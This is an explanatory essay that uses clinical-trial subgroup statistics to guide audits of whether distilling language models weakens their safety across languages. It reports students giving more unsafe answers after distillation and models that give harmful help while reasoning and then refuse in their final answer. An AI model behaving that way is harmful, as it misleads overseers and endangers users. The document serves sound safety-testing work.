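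ISIS-2 enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks at 417 hospitals. Half took aspirin every day for a month and half took a placebo. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported that 804 of 8,587 aspirin patients (9.4%) died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 placebo patients (11.8%). Aspirin cut the risk of vascular death by about a fifth (p < 0.00001).

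The editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of results for different kinds of patient. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that its first line compared birth signs. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the numbers of deaths:

| Birth sign | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
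| All signs | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seems useless for Libras and Geminis, but a result like this was more likely than not. Each sign had about 715 patients in each arm. If aspirin works equally well for everyone, a typical sign should have about 67 deaths with aspirin and 85 with placebo. The difference of 18 deaths has a standard deviation of about 12, so about 7% of the time a sign will have at least as many deaths with aspirin as with placebo. The probability that this happens in at least one of the twelve signs is

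1 − (1 − 0.07)¹² ≈ 58%.

The probability that it happens in two or more is about 20%.

Larger groups reverse less often. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) cites a calculation for trials that found a significant benefit overall, where the true benefit is the same for everyone. If researchers split the patients into thirds in five different ways, making 15 groups, there is a 27% chance that at least one group will appear to do worse with the treatment. The chance that a group will appear to do *significantly* worse is below 1%. So if a student model's average clearly improves, a slight worsening in one language is unremarkable, but a significant one would be much harder to put down to chance.

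### The best group looks too good

Chance also makes the benefit look larger for some signs and smaller for others. With the numbers above, the true cut in deaths is 21% for every sign, but the best of the twelve would show a 38% cut on average and the worst would show almost no effect. The actual results, as Peto describes them, ranged from no apparent benefit for Libra and Gemini to a halving of deaths for Capricorn.

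An earlier trial, ISIS-1, tested the heart drug atenolol. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from a group of breast-cancer researchers, shows that atenolol cut deaths in the first two days by 30% overall but by 71% among Leos. Over the first week, the reduction in deaths was significant only among Scorpios.

Anyone who picks a group because its result is extreme should therefore expect a smaller effect on retesting, even if the effect is real. This applies both to Leos and to the language in which a distilled student model did worst.

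### Aspirin for men only

A similar subgroup analysis affected the approval of aspirin for women. *A randomized trial of aspirin and sulfinpyrazone in threatened stroke* (1978) followed 585 patients for an average of 26 months. Aspirin reduced the risk of stroke or death by 31% overall and by 48% in men, with no significant trend in women. As a result, according to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* (Hextrum and Bennett, 2018), the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for preventing strokes after a transient ischemic attack, or "mini-stroke", only in men, and did not include women until 1998.

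The trial had only 179 women, so it could easily have missed a real benefit for them. If about a fifth of them had a stroke or died, half took aspirin, and aspirin cut their risk by 31%, the result for women would have reached significance only about one time in four. Later trials found that aspirin and similar drugs prevented about a quarter of vascular events in high-risk patients, with significant benefits in both women and men.

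Someone running a safety test would make the same mistake by concluding that distillation did no harm in Swahili because the rise in failures there was not statistically significant. With a few hundred prompts per language, a test can easily miss a real rise.

### Testing the difference itself

The 1978 analysis found a significant effect in men but not in women. That difference in significance doesn't show that the effect itself differed between them. EBCTCG illustrates the problem with an invented trial. Among patients born on even dates, 18 of 500 die with the treatment and 22 of 500 without it. Among those born on odd dates, 22 die with the treatment and 38 without it. The result is significant only for odd dates.

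An interaction test looks at the gap between the two effects. If the effects are d₁ and d₂, with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the test statistic is

z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²).

In the invented trial, the treatment lowers the death rate by 3.2 points for patients born on odd dates and 0.8 points for those born on even dates, with standard errors of about 1.5 and 1.2. The difference between the two effects has a z of about 1.2 and a p-value of 0.22, so there is little reason to think that birth dates matter.

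*Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* applies the interaction test to a real trial. Among people aged 85 and over, 14 taking aspirin and 24 taking placebo had an ischemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). That difference was just significant on its own, but the interaction test gave a p-value of 0.15, and the researchers discounted the apparent benefit.

Interaction tests often miss real differences between subgroups. If a trial has two groups of equal size, the estimated effect in each comes from half the patients, so it has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The difference between the two estimates has four times the variance of the overall estimate, or twice the standard error. A difference between groups must therefore be about twice as large as the overall effect to be equally easy to detect. Tanniou and colleagues warn that a non-significant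 interaction can give a false impression that the treatment works the same way in everyone.

An interaction test also doesn't help much if researchers choose the groups after seeing the results. In ISIS-2, the odds of death with aspirin were 9% higher for Libras and Geminis and 28% lower for everyone else. The test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for those figures. This would be quite strong evidence if someone had chosen the two signs in advance, but the researchers put them together because they looked worst, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve.

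Subgroup results are harder to judge when the groups are plausible. In MERIT-HF, a trial of the drug metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure, deaths fell by about 45% outside the United States but not at all among American patients. The American regulator ran an interaction test after seeing the results and got a p-value of 0.003. According to the drug's US label, it is still not known whether the difference is real. In a trial of another drug, clopidogrel, a test comparing three kinds of patient gave a p-value of 0.042. The English and Welsh authority concluded that the drug benefited all three groups, while the German authority accepted a benefit only for the group with the best result.

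### Correcting for many tests

If a tester runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing real is going on, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

This is the problem of multiplicity. The usual remedy is to require smaller p-values as the number of tests grows. There are several ways to do this, and the table applies three of them to invented p-values for six languages, sorted from smallest to largest. The last three columns show the limit each p-value has to meet.

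| Language | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, A, B, C and D are all significant.

Bonferroni divides 5% by the number of tests, here six, and applies the result to every language. Only A passes.

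Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% divided by the number of tests left, including the current one. That number is six for A, five for B and four for C. A and B pass but C fails, and because the method stops at the first failure, the remaining three tests count as failures too.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 5% by the p-value's rank and dividing by the number of tests. The tester finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values, so A, B and C pass.

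Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of making even one false finding. Holm misses fewer real effects, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except its simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. With a 5% limit, a tester who reports 20 findings should expect about one to be wrong. The two rates are the same when no effect is real, since any finding is then false (*Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*). When some effects are real, Benjamini–Hochberg is more lenient.

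For Libra and Gemini, the Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value of 0.002 by the 66 possible pairs of signs, which gives about 0.13. The correction works only if the researchers know how many comparisons they could have made. Hextrum and Bennett complain that an influential trial of steroids for spinal injuries highlighted a benefit in patients treated within eight hours without reporting how many other time limits the researchers had tried.

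### The languages in which Llama improved

In the first run of the o1-mini experiment, Llama's unsafe-answer rate fell by two or three percentage points (five to ten prompts out of 315) in Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distillation transferred or reinforced safety in these languages.

McNemar's test would need paired labels, but the researchers published only totals, which allow a comparison of two separate proportions. If p₀ and p₁ are the unsafe-answer rates in one language before and after,

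z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / 315].

With rates near 10%, the standard error is about 2.4 points, roughly the size of the drops. Chinese is the best case for a real improvement because Llama gave few unsafe answers in that language. Zhang and colleagues list 24 in their comparison of two judges, though they don't say whether that was before or after distillation. A fall from 24 to 14 has a p-value of about 0.09, well above the 0.005 that a Bonferroni correction for ten languages would require.

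By this estimate, even if distillation had changed nothing, about three of the ten languages would show a drop of at least five prompts and about three would show a rise of that size, so four drops are not surprising.

The calculation probably overstates the role of chance, though, because it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated when both models answered the same prompts. The missing labels could make a large difference. If the drop from 24 to 14 came from ten repairing flips and no harmful ones, an exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.002, which would remain significant after the correction. If it came from 24 repairing flips and 14 harmful ones, the p-value would be about 0.14. A drop of five prompts wouldn't support the claim whatever the labels showed, because even five repairing flips and no harmful ones would give a p-value of 0.06.

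The results by language group could mislead in the same way as those of the 1978 aspirin trial. Llama's rate rose by 3.6 points in the medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai), with a p-value of about 0.016. In the other two groups it rose by less than a point, with p-values above 0.5. An interaction test across the three groups gives a p-value slightly above 0.2, so these results don't establish that distillation harmed only the medium-resource languages. The test has little power, however, and the groups may still differ.

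For Qwen, the answer depends on the scale. Its unsafe-answer rate rose by 1.7 percentage points in the high-resource languages and 6.1 in the low-resource ones, and an interaction test across all three groups gives a p-value of about 0.02. But the rate grew by similar factors in those two groups, about 1.6 and 1.8, and the same test on the ratios gives a p-value of about 0.36. Both p-values are rough because Qwen's published group rates before distillation don't quite match its overall rate. Tanniou and colleagues note that an effect that is uniform on one scale has to vary on another, so researchers should choose the scale in advance. A developer who cares about how many more unsafe answers Swahili speakers will get should use percentage points, while someone asking whether distillation weakened refusals by a similar factor everywhere might prefer ratios.

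### When a missed harm costs more than a false alarm

The ISIS-2 researchers recommend trusting the overall result more than the result in any one group. They expect aspirin to help some kinds of patient more than others but rarely to do net harm to any kind, as long as doctors exclude patients for whom it is clearly unsuitable. There is less reason to expect this of distillation. In the deliberative-alignment experiment described earlier, a Qwen student became safer on two tests but much less safe on a third, and chance would not explain a drop that large.

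The consequences of errors also differ. A regulator who believes a false claim of benefit may approve a useless drug, whereas a safety tester who believes a false alarm may only have to run more prompts. A harm the tester misses reaches users. Suppose that distillation raises the unsafe-answer rate from 10% to 16% in one of ten languages, with 315 prompts in each. A test at the 5% level has about a 61% chance of detecting the increase, and a Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 29%. The correction also reduces the expected number of false alarms in the other nine languages from about one in every two audits to one in every 22. If a false alarm takes an afternoon of retesting, that reduction doesn't justify the lower chance of detecting a real harm.

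The European drug regulator EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) warns that letting researchers choose the most favorable of several results leads to more false claims of benefit. But it calls adjusting for the number of tests "counterproductive" when statisticians run many tests to flag possible risks. It also gives p-values little weight in judging side effects, because a large difference in a serious side effect is a concern whatever the p-value.

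Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024) compare the official guidance on adjusting for multiple comparisons in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* and find no consensus. ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, describes adjustment as useful even for safety data, but describes missed harms as the greater worry. An international working group on safety reporting discusses several methods without clearly recommending any.

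The choice of method also affects how many real side effects a search finds. Haguinet and colleagues tried three methods on data from two trials of a shingles vaccine and checked the results against the vaccine's known side effects. All three methods corrected for multiplicity. The most sensitive one found 80 known effects, but only 60% of its alerts were correct, which implies about 53 false alarms. The most selective one found only 38 known effects, but 90% of its alerts were correct, which implies about four false alarms. These two methods differed in design as well as strictness, since the sensitive one compared each person with themselves at different times and the selective one compared vaccinated people with a control group. Still, a safety team able to check about 53 false alarms would learn of 42 more real effects by using the sensitive method.

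Many drug-safety statisticians look for a middle course. De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* that a single trial can produce several hundred kinds of unexpected medical event. They consider Bonferroni too strict for this purpose and recommend treating any finding as a signal to investigate, not a firm conclusion. Their review found 18 methods that use the way medical events fall into groups, such as heart or skin disorders.

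Seven of those methods correct p-values. One of them applies the false discovery rate twice, first to whole groups of events and then to the events within each flagged group. The other 11 are Bayesian models, most of which use data on related events to estimate the risk of each one. If a drug seems to cause several kinds of heart trouble, such a model gives more weight to a slight rise in another kind, and it pulls an isolated spike back toward the average. A tester could use the same approach for related languages or kinds of harm, which would also reduce the exaggeration in the worst-looking group. However, an earlier review of 73 methods for analyzing side effects found no evidence that trial researchers were using them.

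Some researchers do correct their safety findings for multiple comparisons. *Efficacy and Safety of CAR-T Cell Therapy and Bispecific Antibodies*, a study of cancer patients with kidney damage, made 72 safety comparisons. At the 5% level, about four would be significant by chance if no difference were real. The study found 23, and 17 remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Kidney injury was the most robust of these. The researchers published the p-values before and after correction, so a reader who worries more about missed harms can still look at the six that were no longer significant.

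Most of these methods deal with many side effects in one set of patients, but a distillation audit may cover many kinds of harm in many languages. Tanniou and colleagues searched a decade of statistical papers for methods of analyzing subgroups. Of the 68 they reviewed, none was devoted to finding safety problems limited to particular groups.

Whether testers should correct for the number of languages they tested depends on how they will use the result. If they only want a list of languages to retest, they don't need to correct, because the retest will expose the false alarms. A published claim that distillation harms Bengali needs either the correction or a confirming result on new prompts. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* applies a similar rule to drugs. Researchers who test several doses of one drug should correct for all of them if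 success at any dose would let them claim that the drug works.

A developer who wants to claim that *no* language got worse has to show, for each language, that any rise in unsafe answers is smaller than some acceptable limit. A non-significant result isn't enough, because failing to detect a rise doesn't prove there wasn't one, a point Benda (2017) makes to drug regulators in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*. By EMEA's reasoning, these tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, since every language has to pass and the developer can't pick the most flattering result. But they do need a lot of data. With 315 prompts and an unsafe-answer rate near 10%, a language that shows no change could still have a true rise of nearly five percentage points.

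## What trial researchers do instead of searching subgroups

Besides producing false alarms, splitting a trial's results by one characteristic at a time can give conflicting results for the same patient, because every patient belongs to many subgroups. If a drug seems to help women but not people over 75, a doctor treating an 80-year-old woman doesn't know which result to use. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, recommend combining each patient's characteristics into a single prediction.

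The PATH Statement describes two methods. In risk modeling, researchers predict how likely each patient is to have the outcome, without regard to treatment, and then compare the treatment's effect in patients at low and high risk. In effect modeling, they predict the treatment's effect on each patient directly.

### Grouping patients by risk

Risk modeling often works because a treatment's benefit depends on the patient's risk without it. Kent and colleagues describe a hypothetical treatment that lowers the odds of a bad outcome by 25% but harms 1% of patients, whatever their risk. The table shows the results for three patients.

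| Risk untreated | Risk treated | With the added harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.5 points worse |
| 7% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 0.7 points better |
| 20% | 15.8% | 16.8% | 3.2 points better |

A large trial with an average risk of about 7% would show that the treatment works, even though it does net harm to the patients at lowest risk. Splitting the patients by sex or age could easily miss this harm, because each group contains both high-risk and low-risk patients.

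RITA-3 showed a similar pattern. The trial compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with acute coronary syndrome. Researchers ranked the patients by a risk score that included age, diabetes, smoking and severity of angina. The lower-risk half got no benefit from early invasive treatment, while the eighth of patients at highest risk benefited a great deal.

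Risk modeling also needs fewer tests because it replaces a long list of characteristics with one score. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* (Rekkas, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) describes simulations in which trials were generally too small to detect differences by single characteristics but large enough to detect differences by risk, even with a mediocre risk score.

Kent and colleagues prefer a risk score that other researchers developed on other patients. If there isn't a good one, they advise building one from everyone in the trial, treated and untreated, and leaving out of the model which treatment each patient got.

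### A stroke trial with no average effect

Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 3,010 patients from IST-3, a trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*. The outcome was being alive and independent six months after a stroke, and 35.7% of the patients met it.

The researchers built a model that predicted this outcome from information collected before treatment, such as age and stroke severity. In 83% of pairs made up of one patient who recovered and one who didn't, the model predicted a higher chance of recovery for the one who recovered. The researchers then sorted the patients into quarters by predicted chance of recovery and compared alteplase with the control treatment in each quarter.

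On average, alteplase made little difference. The share of patients with a good outcome was 1.5 percentage points lower with the drug (95% confidence interval 4.9 points lower to 1.9 points higher). But the effect varied with patients' predicted chance of recovery (interaction p = 0.0003). Alteplase seemed to help the half of patients with the worst predicted outcomes and harm the quarter with the best.

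This is the medical counterpart of a distilled student whose unsafe-answer rate hasn't changed. The evidence that the drug's effect varied is stronger than the evidence that it harmed any one quarter of patients, and Huber and colleagues write only that it "might be harmful" to patients with good prospects. They built the risk score from the trial's own data, and PATH advises caution about subgroup findings in trials with no overall effect. Huber and colleagues argue that an exception was reasonable because the patients varied widely and the drug could plausibly do harm.

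### Predicting each patient's effect

Effect modeling can find differences that have nothing to do with risk. The simplest version is a regression with an interaction term for each characteristic, which allows the treatment's effect to vary with age, blood pressure and so on. Many researchers now use a causal forest instead, a method from Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*. One common version works like this:

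1. Draw a random sample of the patients and divide it into two halves, A and B.
2. In half A, try many ways to split the patients in two by a single characteristic, such as being over or under 70. Estimate the treatment's effect on each side, and keep the split where the effects differ most.
3. Split the resulting groups in the same way until they are small. The result is a tree, and the final groups are its leaves.
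4. Sort the patients in half B into the leaves. In each leaf, estimate the effect by comparing B's treated and untreated patients.
5. Repeat all this with many new random samples. A patient's predicted effect is the average of the estimates from the leaves that the patient falls into.

To choose a split, the computer gives each candidate a score. With n₁ and n₂ patients on the two sides and estimated effects τ₁ and τ₂, a typical score is

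[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²] × (τ₁ − τ₂)².

The second factor rewards a large difference in effect, and the first penalizes very uneven splits.

Half B is needed because the computer picked splits where the difference in effect looked large in half A. Suppose a treatment has the same effect in two groups, but the estimated difference between them has a standard error of 2 points. If the computer splits the groups only when the estimates differ by at least 3 points, it will split them about 13% of the time. The estimated difference will then average 3.9 points, but in new patients it would average zero. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, call an estimate "honest" if one set of data is used to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects within them.

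Wager and Athey point out that this doesn't waste half of the data, because the halves are redrawn for each tree, so every patient helps to choose groups in some trees and to estimate effects in others. But each tree still has less data for each task. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests with and without honest estimation on 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that the honest ones could need up to 27% more data to reach the same accuracy. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) cites a simulation, modeled on a clinical trial, in which forests without honest estimation also did better.

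In one of Hou and Fernández-Loría's examples, a treatment helps everyone with a certain trait and harms everyone else by the same amount, so the average effect is zero. A tree that can make only one split has to find that trait among many irrelevant ones. When half of the data is set aside for estimating effects, the tree more often picks an irrelevant trait and estimates no effect in either group. A tree that uses all the data both to choose the split and to estimate effects finds the right trait more often but exaggerates its importance. Honest estimation therefore gives a more reliable figure for the harm in a given group, but it can make the group harder to find.

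### Judging a claimed difference

Statistical methods alone can't settle whether a claimed difference is real. *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) presents ICEMAN, a questionnaire for judging such claims. For a single trial, it has five main questions, each with four possible answers. The table gives the weakest and strongest answers to each question.

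| Question | Weakest answer | Strongest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No, they explained it afterward or predicted the opposite | Yes, in an earlier protocol |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Earlier evidence points the other way | A related trial found the same difference |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p above 0.05 | p of 0.005 or less |
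| Did they test few characteristics, or correct for the number? | More than ten, with no correction | Three or fewer, or a correction |
| For a characteristic measured on a scale, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs? | They picked the cutoff that gave the largest difference | They used the full range of values |

The user then rates the claim's overall credibility as very low, low, moderate or high. These ratings correspond roughly to a less than 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or more than 75% chance that the difference is real. One answer of the weakest kind usually limits the rating to moderate, and two limit it to low.

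The p-value gets no more weight than the other answers. The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), illustrates this with a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in injured patients. Given within an hour of injury, the drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32%, but given after three hours, it seemed to raise them by 44%. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, yet the manual rates the claim that timing changes the drug's effect as only moderately credible, partly because no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

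In another of the manual's examples, researchers tested more than 20 characteristics of patients having surgery on a neck artery. The surgery seemed to help less in patients taking only low-dose aspirin. A later trial assigned the aspirin dose at random and found the opposite.

The manual also advises suspicion when groups have a natural order and only one in the middle stands out. After distillation from o1-mini, Llama got noticeably worse only on the medium-resource languages. This pattern is one more reason to doubt that distillation harmed those languages in particular.

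### How the two methods have done

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited PATH and analyzed data from 162 trials. They rated each claimed difference in treatment effect using four of the five ICEMAN questions and counted it as credible if the rating was moderate or high.

| | Risk models | Effect models |
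|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed a difference in effect | 23 | 31 |
| Claims judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The effect models tested a median of 17 characteristics, mostly with little earlier evidence for any of them. Only ten reports checked an effect model on outside data, usually another trial. Nine of those ten made credible claims, compared with one of the 21 that claimed a difference without such a check.

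Twelve effect models used data from trials with no overall effect. Researchers claimed to have found a difference with eleven of them, but Selby and colleagues judged only three of those claims credible.

Different analyses of the same data could also disagree. Two teams applied causal forests to the same pair of blood-pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied. In another report, some algorithms gave different answers when the researchers changed only the random seed.

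The gap between 87% and 32% probably overstates the advantage of risk modeling. A risk model tests one score, has strong theory behind it and usually has fixed cutoffs, so it does well on the ICEMAN questions almost by design. The reviewers also weighted outside checks heavily, which helps explain why nine of the ten checked models passed. Two of the four reviewers had been closely involved in producing the PATH Statement. A rating of "credible" describes the evidence for a claim, and in most cases nobody has found out whether the claim was true.

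Of the 23 differences that risk models found, 13 were only in the absolute effect, with about the same relative effect at every level of risk. These differences can matter a great deal to patients, but they are expected, because the same relative effect produces a larger absolute effect in patients at higher risk. Risk models can miss more surprising differences. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, an effect model predicted no benefit for nearly half of the patients, those with lower levels of the inflammation marker C-reactive protein. The risk model didn't include that marker, and it performed worse than the effect model on outside data.

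### A risk score for prompts

For a distilled model, the natural risk score is how close the base student was to giving an unsafe answer. A tester can estimate this by sampling many answers to each prompt and counting the unsafe ones. The tester can also compare the model's probability of starting with a refusal to its probability of starting to comply. This takes less compute but is less reliable if the model sometimes switches between refusing and complying partway through an answer.

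This fits the finding that quantized reward models mostly reversed close decisions. Distillation may have a different effect, so a tester should check that the score predicts which prompts the model handles differently after distillation.

PATH favors an outside score, which is easy to get here from other models' answers to the same prompts. A request that most models answer unsafely is probably risky for a new student too.

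The test for whether distillation affected low-risk and high-risk prompts differently also carries over. Let s be a prompt's risk score, and let T be 0 for the base student and 1 for the distilled one. The tester fits the model

log odds of an unsafe answer = a + bs + cT + dsT,

allowing for the fact that each prompt appears under both students. If d is zero, distillation multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by the same factor at every level of risk. If d isn't zero, the factor depends on the risk.

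As with the easy and hard safety tests discussed earlier, a factor that is the same for every prompt affects some prompts more than others. The damage in percentage points is greatest for prompts where safe and unsafe responses were already about equally likely.

This may explain some differences between languages, such as Qwen's larger rise in low-resource languages after distillation from o1-mini. Distillation may have done more visible damage there only because Qwen's refusals were already weaker in those languages. If safety in a language declines much more than its risk scores predict, the extra decline probably needs an explanation specific to that language.

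A risk score doesn't measure how serious an unsafe answer would be. It will also miss the loss of one specific kind of refusal, such as refusing to write disinformation, if the base student reliably refused such requests. Detecting that loss requires an effect model that includes characteristics such as the topic, the language and the type of jailbreak.

Effect modeling is easier with prompts than with patients because a tester can see both students' answers to each prompt. The tester can therefore train an ordinary classifier to predict harmful flips and check its predictions directly on held-out prompts. Wager and Athey describe such a direct check as generally impossible with patients. Testers don't need a causal forest, but they still need to find a pattern in one set of data and measure it in another.

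### Two ways to create a false pattern

Sampled answers are noisy, so a tester who ranks prompts by the base student's answers can't use the same answers to measure change. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has a 10% chance of an unsafe answer both before and after distillation, so nothing has changed. The tester samples five answers per prompt from each student and groups the prompts by the base student's results. On average, the results will look like this:

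| Base student's five answers | Prompts | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None unsafe | 590 | 0% | 10% |
| At least one unsafe | 410 | 24% | 10% |

Distillation appears to have damaged the safest prompts and repaired the riskiest ones because of regression to the mean. A group chosen for an extreme result tends to look more ordinary when measured again. Here, the safest group contains prompts on which the base student did well by chance, and the riskiest contains those on which it did badly by chance. The table looks just like a hidden harm behind a steady average, so a tester who expected such a harm could easily believe they had found one.

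The solution is to use the five answers only for grouping and sample new ones from the base student for the comparison. Both groups will then show about 10% before and after.

Medical researchers make the same mistake when they build a risk score from untreated patients alone. The score partly reflects those patients' bad luck, which the treated patients don't share, so the treatment can seem to help high-risk patients more than it does. Rekkas and colleagues describe work by Abadie and colleagues, who found large biases of this kind in two randomized experiments. Their remedies included predicting each person's risk from a model fitted without that person's data, and repeatedly splitting the sample, with one part used for the risk score and the other for estimating effects.

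Running the base student once at temperature zero removes most of the noise, but grouping prompts by whether its response was labeled safe is still misleading, because only prompts in the safe group can get worse and only those in the unsafe group can improve.

A tester can also create a false pattern by grouping prompts by something measured after distillation. The ICEMAN manual describes a trial of intensive insulin treatment in intensive care. More patients died with intensive than with conventional treatment among those who stayed less than three days, but fewer did among those who stayed longer. Intensive treatment shortened stays, so a patient on conventional treatment had to be healthier to leave within three days. The two short-stay groups therefore weren't comparable.

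Grouping prompts by the length of the distilled student's answers can cause the same problem. Suppose the student answers each of the 1,000 unchanged prompts once, and that unsafe answers are always long while only 20% of safe answers are. The distilled student will write about 280 long answers, of which 100 (36%) will be unsafe. The base student's rate on those 280 prompts will be about 10%. Distillation will appear to have made the model much less safe on questions that call for a long answer, and perfectly safe on all the others.

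Testers can safely group prompts by language and topic, because distillation can't change them. They can also group by the teacher's own answer, if they collect it separately. It isn't safe to group by whether the distilled student refused or by the kind of harm a judge sees in its answer. Reading the new unsafe answers can still give testers good ideas about what went wrong, as long as they check those ideas on other prompts.

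### Where prompts are unlike patients

PATH's caution about trials with no overall effect makes sense because such a trial gives researchers little reason to expect differences between subgroups. A tester can check for evidence of changes directly by counting the flips in both directions and comparing them with the noise floor, which is the number of flips the base student produces when run twice. If the count is no higher than that, there is little point in searching for a group that got worse. If it is far higher, behavior on individual examples has changed even though the average has stayed steady.

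The mix of prompts in a safety test is also less meaningful than the mix of patients in a trial. Patients in a trial have the disease, even if they aren't typical of everyone who has it, whereas a tester chooses the prompts. MultiJail has 315 prompts in each language, so Javanese counts as much as English. Adding 1,000 blunt requests that every model refuses would lower the fraction harmed without making anyone safer. Such choices affect the rate within a group less than the overall rate, although the group's rate still depends on which prompts represent it.

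Attackers can seek out a model's failures, whereas patients don't try to join the group a drug harms. Someone who discovers that a model answers dangerous questions in one language can ask all their questions in it. A group's share of the test prompts, or even of ordinary traffic, is therefore a poor guide to how much its failures matter.

For the same reason, testers shouldn't follow ICEMAN's advice to apply the overall result to every group when a subgroup claim has low credibility. That advice is sensible for a drug, because a false claim can deprive people of a treatment that works, as happened with aspirin for women. In a safety test, a missed harm usually does more damage than a false alarm, so it is better to treat a doubtful finding as a reason to test again.

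Testers' greatest advantage over trial researchers is that they can easily test again with new prompts. Schandelmaier and colleagues note that attempts to replicate subgroup findings from trials are extremely rare, and a new trial can take years. In the earlier example, a test with 315 prompts had a 61% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 16% in one language. With 1,000 new prompts, the chance would be about 98%.

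The new prompts have to be different requests, since rewording the old ones mostly tests the same weaknesses again. Prompts in languages such as Javanese may also need a native speaker to write or check them, which costs more but is still far cheaper than another trial.

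## An audit worked through from plan to decision

Suppose a company has distilled a small assistant from a larger model's answers to everyday instructions. The assistant will serve customers in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, and the company wants to know whether distillation made it less safe. The company and all its results are fictional.

### The plan

Before generating any answers, the company writes down what it will compare, which harms it will look for and what results would stop the release. It will compare the distilled student with the base student, both at temperature zero on the server that customers will use. It will test three kinds of harm (harassment, fraud and weapons) in four languages, with 100 prompts in each of the 12 groups. Native speakers write the prompts in each language, and no request appears twice. Another 600 harmless prompts that look risky will show whether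 the student has started to refuse too much.

A judge model labels each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. If a student shows its reasoning, the auditor also has to decide in the plan whether to judge that reasoning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, judged it separately, because a model can give harmful help while reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. They also tracked how many responses had a final answer, since a missing answer isn't a refusal. The measured change in safety depended on which responses were included. When they turned on reasoning in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the unsafe-answer rate rose by 2.5 points over all final answers, but by 3.2 points over the prompts that got a final answer in both modes.

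The company distills three students, A, B and C, which differ only in their random seeds, and chooses A in advance as the one it hopes to release. B and C will help show whether a problem comes from the method or from one unlucky run. The company also runs the base student twice to measure the noise floor.

Finally, the plan sets limits that depend on severity:

| Severity | Example | Largest acceptable rise in a group's unsafe-answer rate |
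|---|---|---|
| Low | A crude insult | 10 points |
| Medium | Usable help with fraud | 3 points |
| High | Working instructions for a weapon | None: one new unsafe answer stops the release |

For the low and medium levels, a group passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the rise is below the limit. Otherwise, a group could pass just because the test was too small to detect harm. For example, *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items in no identifiable language and 4 of 46 safe items in English. The eight-point gap wasn't statistically significant, but the test had only about an 11% chance of detecting a gap that size.

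The company sets its limits now because, once it has the results, it could easily choose limits that they meet. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a method of speeding up models changes their safety. Kadadekar set one of the pass marks at about four times the largest difference in the data, and acknowledges that this is circular. Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions before analyzing their quantized models, and two were wrong. One of the wrong predictions was that a common 8-bit format would change no more decisions than restarting the server does. Without the written predictions, readers could not have known that this result was a surprise.

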